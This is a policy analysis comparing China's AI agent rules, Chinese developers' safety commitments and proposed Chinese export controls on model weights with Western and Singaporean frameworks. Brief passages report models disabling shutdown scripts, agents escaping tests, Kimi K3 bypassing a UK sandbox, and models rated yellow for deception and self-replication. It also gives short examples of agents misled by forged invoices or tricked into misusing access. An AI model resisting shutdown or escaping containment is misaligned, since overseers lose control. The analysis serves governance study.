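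Geopolitechs connects this approach to a common view among Chinese experts that stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. The limits should work if the agent cannot change them, but switching it off is less certain to work, because TC260 reported in September that some models had disabled the script meant to shut them down.

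By then TC260 had also made agents' behaviour the main example in its principle on preventing loss of control. CAC helped issue the Opinions and guided work on Framework 3.0, so the change probably reflects new thinking about agents and not just a difference between two agencies.

The Opinions also divide agents by where people use them and how much harm they could cause. In sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the sector's regulator decide what agents may be used for and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

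### Legal force

The Opinions are a policy document, according to Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a guide by Chinese lawyers. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "guidelines". Most clauses direct officials to study, explore or encourage something, so a company would find it hard to violate them. The clause on sensitive sectors is firmer, but it directs regulators to act under existing laws and standards, so any penalty would have to come from those.

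The rules on companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. Some commentators say the Opinions became enforceable that day, but they have probably confused the two documents.

Agents can still be subject to binding law. The 2023 Interim Measures cover agents that generate text for the public, just as they cover chatbots. More law may follow. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation.

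### One agent from launch to retirement

Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 is more practical than the Opinions, though it has no legal force. OhmyNews compares it to personnel management: an organisation gives the agent an identity, delegates limited powers to it, approves its important actions and closes its accounts when it stops using the agent. This fits the framework's broader advice, reported by CNR, that companies should build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and retirement.

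Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to answer customers' questions about orders. Under Appendix 2, the shop first gives the agent a unique identity. If the agent used an employee's account instead, the shop could not easily tell whether the agent or the employee had opened a customer's file. TC260 lists stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authorisation among the main risks of agents.

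The shop next applies least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. This agent needs to read order records but not to move money. The Mondaq guide gives the example of a customer-service agent that was supposed only to check orders but issued refunds because its permissions were too broad.

If the shop wants the agent to handle refunds, it could let the agent prepare each one and have an employee approve any above 200 yuan. Appendix 2 requires human approval for high-risk actions, but approval works only if the employee can judge the request. The Mondaq guide describes a financial assistant that recommends an urgent payment after being misled by a forged invoice. A manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment, and the records then show a properly authorised transaction.

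The Opinions call for verifiable and traceable records of what agents do in key settings, and suggest exploring blockchain for this purpose. Good records depend on the earlier steps. The six Western agencies warn that if someone tricks an agent with too much access into misusing it, the logs can "appear legitimate and delay detection", as quoted in *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, an article by the software company Zuplo.

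When the shop retires the agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and stops any processes still running. Otherwise, an attacker could use a forgotten account that still had access to customers' orders. Stored credentials are dangerous even while an agent is in use. In another case from the Mondaq guide, an administrator's agent kept a login key in its memory, and an ordinary user got the agent to create an unauthorised account.

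### The standards in preparation

The mandatory national standard on agent safety, which was still being drafted in September 2026, could go further than the Opinions. The Opinions support mandatory standards in sectors such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, but do not propose one for all agents.

A major Chinese standards body had already published a 90-page report that described 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The newsletter describes the report as a move from occasional warnings about products such as the autonomous agent OpenClaw towards more systematic governance.

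China has gone beyond proposals on agent identity. OhmyNews describes GB/Z 185-2026 as a standard for agent identity that Appendix 2 builds on. The Z marks it as a guidance document, which has less weight than a recommended standard. This description is second-hand and may be too narrow, since the Opinions treat identity as one part of a larger system for connecting agents.

### Comparing the controls

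NIST's work on AI agents is at an early stage. Its concept paper explores how companies could authenticate agents and define their permissions, and may lead to a demonstration project, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Pillsbury notes that the initiative is not binding, though NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and government purchasing. In late October, NIST was still setting out general principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

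Singapore's framework gives more practical advice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends identity management and access controls so that companies can trace and control an agent's actions. It also asks them to define who is responsible at each stage, inside the company and among its suppliers. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

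The EU has no separate law on agents. The AI Act covers them as AI systems, or through its rules for the models they run on. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, so it would have to keep automatic logs and let a person oversee and stop it, although the EU has postponed these duties. An agent that books holidays would face far fewer requirements.

The American column below combines NIST's work with the advice of the six agencies, two of which are American.

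| Control | China | United States | Singapore | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique identity for each agent; registration platforms planned | NIST is studying how to authenticate agents | Unique, verifiable identity linked to a supervisor | Registration of many high-risk systems, but not of each agent |
| Least privilege | Minimum permissions | Minimum access, for the shortest time needed | Minimum tools and data | General cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems |
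| Human approval | Required for high-risk actions; user has the final say | NIST is studying authorisation | Agent must ask when company policy requires it | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Logging | Traceable records in key settings | Advice warns of misleading logs | Traceable actions | Automatic logs for high-risk systems |
| Withdrawal | Remove credentials and stop remaining processes | Revoke access and isolate the agent | General access controls | A way to stop high-risk systems; no rule on credentials |
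| Checks before use | Filing and testing in sensitive sectors | No federal requirement for agents | Voluntary | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems |
| Legal force | Guidance; mandatory standard in drafting | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed |

Singapore's entries on identity and permissions come from a summary by LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI testing tools.

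### Which matches matter

Most of the matches are ordinary computer security practices. Computer scientists set out the principle of least privilege in the 1970s, and companies have long logged employees' actions and closed the accounts of those who leave. A Chinese committee and a Singaporean agency could both apply these practices to agents without reading each other's work. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes the same principles, and its companion report on agents begins with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.

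There is also evidence of a common source. The Mondaq guide bases its list of threats on the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, an international non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities. The threats include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and poisoned memory. The later Framework 3.0 has four groups of agent risks that cover much the same problems, and it uses the guide's Chinese term for a hijacked goal. Chinese and Western security engineers clearly share a vocabulary, though TC260 may not have copied OWASP.

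Chinese companies also take some part in international work on standards for agents. Huawei and Lenovo belong to a Linux Foundation association that works on such standards, according to Geopolitechs. In July 2026 four China Mobile engineers submitted a proposed test for agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sets out 55 measures in four categories. Anyone can submit a draft, so this one shows that Chinese engineers are taking part but not that others agree with them.

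Shared security controls still help against loss of control. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* argues, the agents that escaped their tests in 2026 showed that risk depends on credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. A deceptive agent can do less damage if it cannot reach the internet or spend money.

But many organisations have not put these controls in place. In a survey by Kiteworks, reported by Zuplo, 63 per cent could not enforce limits on what their agents were used for, and 60 per cent could not quickly stop one that misbehaved. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in such results, but they suggest that agreement among guidance documents is weak evidence of what organisations do.

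In substance, the Chinese Opinions are closest to the EU AI Act. Both impose stricter checks on AI in sensitive uses and allow recalls. This weakens OhmyNews's claim that China regulates what AI does while other countries focus on where people use it or how powerful it is. The EU adopted its system two years earlier, so Chinese officials could have drawn on it, but the similarity alone does not prove that they did. Chinese officials have not yet specified which uses of agents will need filing or testing.

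China's approach matches international frameworks less closely on human control. Singapore emphasises the responsibility of the organisation that deploys an agent, while the clause on decisions in China's Opinions gives the final say to the agent's user. If an employer's agent rejects a job applicant, the user with the final say is presumably the employer. EU data protection law gives the applicant a right to human review of some fully automated decisions. China's personal information law has a comparable protection, but the Opinions' clause does not mention people affected by someone else's agent.

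China and the United States also approach agent identity differently. NIST is studying how a company can recognise and authorise agents on its own systems. China's plan includes public registration platforms that would list an agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates. Such a register could help people check an unfamiliar agent, but it could also let officials monitor agents throughout the economy. The Opinions require agents to respect "mainstream societal values", a requirement with no counterpart in the American or Singaporean controls.

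### What would change for foreign suppliers

Foreign companies can currently treat Appendix 2 as advice, but a mandatory standard would make its requirements a condition of sale in China. An agent that met all of Singapore's recommendations would then still be illegal to sell there if it lacked an identity the Chinese standard required.

A supplier's compliance costs would depend on what the standard required. If it required only least privilege, approval steps and good records, the supplier could reuse most of its engineering and prepare new documents. If it also required Chinese communication protocols and registration on a Chinese platform, the supplier might need a separate version of its product. This second possibility is plausible because the Opinions promote China's own agent interoperability protocols and support for domestic operating systems.

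OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the standard would probably first affect other foreign companies, such as those that build agents into cars, phones, medical equipment and business software. These companies should get some warning, because World Trade Organization rules require China to notify other members and accept comments if a planned mandatory standard departs from international ones and could significantly affect trade.

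Meeting the standard might not be enough for a foreign company to enter the Chinese market. Just over two weeks before the Opinions came out, China's foreign investment review office blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy interprets this as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. The decision concerned who could own a Chinese developer, but a foreign company trying to sell agents to Chinese hospitals or police forces could face similar suspicion.

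## What Chinese companies promise and what they publish

Chinese developers' safety promises read much like Western ones, but Chinese and Western companies differ more in what they publish afterwards. By June 2026, none of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published a frontier safety framework, and the documents for their newest models contained almost nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

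### Two texts with similar wording

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 companies signed a Chinese counterpart, the AI Safety Commitments, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, MIIT. The TC260 Framework came from a different part of the government.

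AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists six areas covered by the Chinese text: safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. The Carnegie Endowment found "strong similarity" to the Seoul text. CAICT and several partners released an expanded version in July 2025, and the table's Chinese column combines both versions.

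| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Inside and outside the company, for severe and novel threats | For severe threats; also regular penetration tests of infrastructure |
| Thresholds | The point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Not releasing a model | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | No comparable promise |
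| Transparency | A published safety framework; public reports on what models can and cannot do | Openness about what frontier models can and cannot do |
| Outside testing | External red-teaming; incentives for outsiders to report flaws | CAICT plans to check companies' progress, partly through tests |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of data and infrastructure |

The two texts match most closely on red-teaming, but they could still lead to different tests. One Chinese clause asks companies to prioritize the reliability of their models in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could satisfy it by checking whether a medical chatbot recommends the right dose, which is useful but reveals little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

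The texts differ more on thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, a company decides in advance how much danger it would accept. It might decide, for example, that a model must not help a biology student make a known pathogen, and then test whether it can. The "baseline" in the Chinese commitments could mean the same thing, but it could also mean a minimum standard of quality.

The most important difference between the Seoul and Chinese commitments is the promise not to deploy a model under certain conditions. MLex (2025) notes that the Seoul frameworks are supposed to explain when a developer may not deploy a model. Neither AGORA's summary nor the Chinese clauses quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contain such a promise. A Chinese signatory could therefore find a dangerous ability, report it and release the model without breaking its commitments.

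### Who signed, and what they did next

Only three Chinese companies are known to have signed the Seoul text. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies were added on 7 February 2025. Z.ai also signed the Chinese text. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese text, along with Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others.

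The low Chinese turnout at Seoul did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. The people who drafted the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

All three Chinese signatories seem to have missed the Paris deadline. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no safety framework: China's 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), France's Mistral, the American company Inflection, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The list included all three Chinese signatories but only three of the 17 others that had signed by then. Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

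METR (2025) listed twelve companies with frontier AI safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. None of them is from mainland China. In June 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still gave the total as twelve.

DeepSeek may have become an exception. The Future of Life Institute found no framework from the company in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, but ITHome has reported on a DeepSeek policy about the "systemic risks" of open-source AI. That policy would count as a framework only if it links specific capabilities to thresholds and safeguards.

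The Chinese commitments have also had some follow-up. In July 2025, signatories including DeepSeek reportedly described how they had carried out their original promises. The same month, CAICT presented the expanded version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reports that this version added clauses on frontier risks and international cooperation, and that CAICT planned to put it into practice through company disclosures and tests.

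The new clause on frontier risks is a modest sign of convergence. It calls for companies to do more to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields", and it comes from an institute under MIIT, so the concern extends beyond CAC and its experts. But the July text seems to have been mainly a plan for further work by the alliance, and the 17 signatures are on the December version.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

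The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the extreme risks of AI. Its summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent each company a survey, and seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. One of the seven was Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

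The experts used American letter grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each of the six areas, then averaged the six results. It gave the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules to help them judge Chinese companies fairly.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
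|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Between the two editions, the top three companies' average lead over the three Chinese companies grew from about 1.3 points to 1.6. Changes in method may explain part of this increase, because the institute added one expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

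Some Chinese companies ranked above some Western ones. Mistral, a European company, came last, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher than xAI, even though xAI has published a framework and they have not.

All three Chinese companies received an F for both risk assessment and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. They did better on current harms, which is graded partly on outside benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- and DeepSeek got a D-. The experts praised Alibaba Cloud for better-than-expected benchmark results and for being more open than its peers about its models' misaligned behaviour.

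A low grade can mean that a company does little safety work or publishes little about it. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell which. Some indicators also favour Western companies. One tracks reports to a G7 scheme, although China is not in the G7, and another records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that Z.ai answered, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

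### What the model documents contain

The index lists the relevant parts of the EU Code beside many of its indicators, so readers can compare the Code's provisions with what the Chinese companies had made public by June 2026. The experts did not grade companies on compliance with the Code.

| What the EU Code asks for | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | None published | None published | None published |
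| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | None reported for V4 | No details given for GLM-5 | None reported for Qwen 3.5 |
| Tests for dangerous cyber abilities | None reported | A benchmark score, but no risk assessment | None reported |
| Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Outside testing before release | No public mention | None commissioned | No public mention |
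| A detailed description of intended behaviour | None published | None published | None published |
| Signature on the Code | No public position | No public position | No public position |

This comparison is a little unfair to the Chinese companies, because a company could follow the Code while publishing little. But none of the three has said it follows the Code, and their main Western rivals publish much of this material anyway.

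Z.ai's report on GLM-5 gives the model's score as 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability, while Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.7's result on the same benchmark as evidence about risk. Anthropic also added an attempt to exploit a version of the Firefox browser and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Chinese developers are already running some of the right tests, but Z.ai's report does not explain what the score means for safety or what the company would do if it rose.

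Meta has published an example of such an explanation. It reported that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. It then argued that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". This gives outsiders a conclusion to examine, even if they doubt it.

Z.ai told the institute that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations. The company therefore tests its models for some kinds of harm, but outsiders cannot tell which kinds or how well GLM-5 did.

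The index does not cover Moonshot, so it offers no comparable record for Kimi K3.

### A Chinese framework that companies could use

Chinese developers could base their policies on a Chinese framework instead of a Western one. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers largely the same topics as the frameworks on METR's list.

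It sets two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, such as evidence that a model has an ability that could contribute to serious harm. A "red line" marks a risk that nobody should accept. The two lines create three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use the model.
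- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

Assessors place a model in a zone by considering together where people will use it, who or what might cause the harm, and whether the model has the abilities the harm would require. A model that can write malware would be more worrying as an agent with internet access than as a chatbot on an isolated computer. This method is closer to the EU Code than TC260's five grades are, because the red line leads to a decision about a particular model.

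The laboratory applied the framework in the 2025 study that Jack Clark discussed in his newsletter. None of the Chinese or Western models crossed a red line. The results for the yellow line varied by risk:

| Risk | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| AI research without human control | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
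| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |

These results are old, especially for cyberattacks, where models have since improved greatly. In the last row, the researchers found that many models knew enough to be a concern, but did not show that this knowledge would help someone build a weapon in practice.

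Concordia AI and the laboratory have since produced version 2.0. No major Chinese company is known to have adopted either version. The laboratory develops models, but it is a state-backed research institution, so its use of its own framework is weak evidence of what commercial developers would accept.

### Why Chinese companies publish so little

Lower capability, which might give Chinese models less need of these tests, seems at most a partial explanation. It may partly apply to DeepSeek, which was outside the top ten on the leaderboard the institute used to choose companies in April 2026. But a weaker model should make a safety report easier to write, because the company could show that the model falls below every threshold. Naver, G42 and Cohere have all published frameworks without leading the field. The Shanghai laboratory's results also make it hard to argue that Chinese models were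 too weak to test.

The companies' reliance on the regulator explains more. The institute's experts criticised all three for deferring to government guidance, calling this "complete passivity" about the most advanced systems. A company that has to prepare thousands of test questions for its filing has good reason to assign its safety staff to them, even though the questions reveal little about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

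Chinese standards may eventually fill this gap. A draft standard from Shanghai covers the testing of models that handle text, images and sound. It lists biological and chemical weapons, malicious software, deception and self-replication among possible high-risk abilities. But according to the Future of Life Institute, its section on what to evaluate covers only help with cyberattacks. If regulators adopted the draft and extended those tests, the companies that now wait for official instructions would probably run them.

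Companies may also tell the state more than they tell the public. Confidential filings could explain why companies leave information about training data or content tests out of what they publish, but not why weapons tests are missing, because the filing does not ask for them. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, so the state had no unpublished outside report on that model to see. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have run private tests, but there is no public evidence either way.

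The least charitable explanation is that the companies are not very interested in frontier safety work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether China's efforts are "mostly talk". The Carnegie Endowment thought the government supported the safety association CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth. If officials do not reward safety work, a company under heavy commercial pressure may see little reason to pay for it.

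Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. He was the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index to sign. Yet Z.ai has not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

Reliance on the regulator fits the evidence best overall, because it explains why Chinese companies can test extensively and still publish nothing about the most severe risks. It does not excuse Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, which specifically promised to publish a framework whether or not Chinese law required one.

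### Western companies have weakened their promises

A Chinese developer could reasonably object that its Western rivals are asking it to match promises they no longer keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protection. One of the experts said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

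Western policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including five since February 2026, starting with version 3.0. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning from experience, but it makes any single promise less dependable.

Western testing has gaps as well. None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and none had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely. A Chinese company that copied the best Western practice would still have no outside check on the quality of its internal tests.

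The objection is strongest on the promise not to deploy. In 2024 the leading Western companies had made this promise, and the Chinese companies that signed only the domestic text had not. By 2026 the two groups had become more alike because the Western companies had weakened their commitments. This is convergence of a kind, but Chinese companies did nothing to bring it about.

Convergence is much weaker on publication. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still publish detailed test results, which the index's experts criticised at length. The experts had far less to examine from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A Chinese company could close much of that gap, without promising to pause anything, by publishing the tests it already runs and explaining what results would lead it to delay a release.

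## Open-weight models and export controls

Chinese companies publish little about how they test their most advanced models, but many release the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or change it. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on the weights of its largest and best models. The proposal uses the language of Western safety policy, but it would make it easier for a developer to release such a model publicly than to license it to a single foreign customer.

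### Why a developer cannot take a release back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user, add a filter, correct a fault or switch the model off. It loses these powers over downloaded copies, and it cannot recall them, make users install a safer version or see what users ask. Users can also train an open model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, which costs far less than building the model. If testers find a fault later, as UK testers did when Kimi K3 bypassed their sandbox, the fault stays in the copies already downloaded.

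Downloaded copies of open-weight models are hard to regulate under any of the frameworks. China's filing system can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public, but it does not apply to a Brazilian company that runs a downloaded Chinese model for Brazilian users. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but that would only remove the official download. California requires developers to report serious incidents, but a developer may never hear about one involving someone else's copy.

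People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026) cites an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Many of these are probably repeat or automated downloads, but no developer could trace all the copies. The newspaper also argues that open models let businesses keep private data on their own servers and let poorer countries get advanced AI cheaply. A ban on open release would reduce the risk but also sacrifice these benefits.

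### How China, the EU and the United States treat open weights

In Framework 3.0, TC260 criticises the safety mechanisms of both open and closed models without saying which are worse. For the most serious risks, the mechanisms of open models are worse, because the developer cannot fix copies that others have downloaded.

The EU AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. A provider that makes the weights public, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model, need not prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. The provider must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption normally ends at 10^25 training operations, the threshold for systemic risk. Above that, the provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

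That limit already matters for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2×10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. The Act places weaker limits on people who later modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become the model's new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less than that.

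The United States does not require a federal licence to release model weights. In January 2025 the previous administration issued a rule controlling exports of weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the rule exempted open-weight models and the government rescinded it in May. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. California and New York apply their AI laws to both open and closed models, but only above the same 10^26 threshold. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that threshold by 20 October 2026.

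Washington has been more willing to restrict closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Because Anthropic runs these models itself, it could carry out a request that the developer of an open model could not.

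### What Announcement 48 proposes

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six proposed bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. Restricted technologies need an export licence.

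The banned AI technologies include tools that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents for defence or critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The restricted group covers some AI agents, chip designs, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and tools that find software vulnerabilities. It also covers the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

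- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

"Core technology" includes the weights, important versions saved during training, source code and training methods. The ranking test is vague. ChinaTalk reports that the draft does not name a ranking body, and that the rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency.

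Published accounts disagree about how these tests fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the restriction covers models trained on "important data" that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who worked from the announcement and its annex, treat training on such data as a separate reason for restriction, as does Akin's summary. The lawyers' reading is more reliable. Under it, a small model could need a licence because of its data, and a very large one could need a licence without any such data.

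The important-data entry does not apply if the data was lawfully public. It also does not apply if the important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data used and the developer meets several safety conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing that data. Neither exception exempts a model that meets one of the three tests above.

The draft would not restrict most ordinary use. The Ministry of Commerce said in published answers to reporters that the controls would not apply when foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, website or application programming interface (API). The large-model controls also exclude lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

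Technology already made public through open release or academic papers is also excluded. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out that this exclusion does not cover a model's first release, because the model is not yet public. The first release would qualify for automatic licensing, which the ministry says would let companies export almost as soon as they report. The ministries have yet to define the procedure or who is eligible.

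A registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they export any listed technology, and must also register exports already under way. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner or controller, and the Ministry of Commerce can add other cases. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that companies must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value on the form. Registration notifies the government but does not require its approval.

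An open release has no single recipient, so it fits this form awkwardly. ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Early practice suggests that companies read it that way. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that a state media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. State media had reason to publicise smooth cases, but these two show that registration could take less than a week.

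Comments closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since changed or adopted the draft. Developers continued to release large open models. On 21 November People's Daily reported that Moonshot had recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model. The original Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), so the new model should be well above the draft's threshold.

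### An open model and a licensed one

Two hypothetical models show how the draft would work if the ministries adopted it unchanged. Egret has 2.4 trillion parameters and took 3×10^25 operations to train. Its developer wants to publish the weights for anyone to use. Tern has only 400 billion parameters and took 8×10^24 operations to train, but it ranks eighth in the world on a widely used coding test. Its developer wants to license the weights to a bank in Singapore, which would run Tern on its own computers. Neither developer used core or important data.

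| Question | Egret, released openly | Tern, licensed to a bank |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations? | No | No |
| At least two trillion parameters? | Yes | No |
| In the global top ten? | Does not matter, since one test is enough | Probably yes, for coding |
| Already public? | No, this is the first release | No |
| Procedure before the catalogue takes effect | Register, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax | Register |
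| Procedure afterwards | Automatic licence | Ordinary export licence |
| Who receives the weights? | Anyone | One identified bank |

Tern's developer would need a letter of intent from the government before negotiating seriously with the bank, and then a licence. The developer could avoid both by keeping Tern in China and letting the bank use it through an API. If it ran Tern on its own cloud servers in Singapore, it might get an automatic licence. If Tern fell to twelfth place before delivery, and ranked no higher on any other list that counts, the developer would not need a licence.

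Once Egret is public, Chinese export controls no longer cover its weights, though they still cover any unpublished training code. A criminal group could download Egret and train it to help with cyberattacks without breaking Chinese export law. In the EU, Egret would lose the open-source exemption because its training passed 10^25 operations. It would fall below the thresholds in California and New York.

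### Danger or industrial advantage

The Ministry of Commerce gives safety as its main reason for the AI controls. It says it wants to prevent technology from escaping control or spreading improperly, and to keep AI under human control. It warns that AI-written malware could attack critical infrastructure or government systems, and that "non-state actors" who obtained it could threaten humanity as a whole. It also says China followed international practice. The threshold of 10^26 operations supports this, since it also appears in California's law and in the rescinded American export rule.

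The safety explanation fits the cyber entries well, because China is restricting the spread of these technologies for the harm they could do. The draft bans the export of AI that generates malware. It also requires a licence to export tools that find software vulnerabilities if they reach certain benchmark results, a rule similar to a dangerous-capability threshold in a Western safety policy. The biomedical list bans the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, for the same reason.

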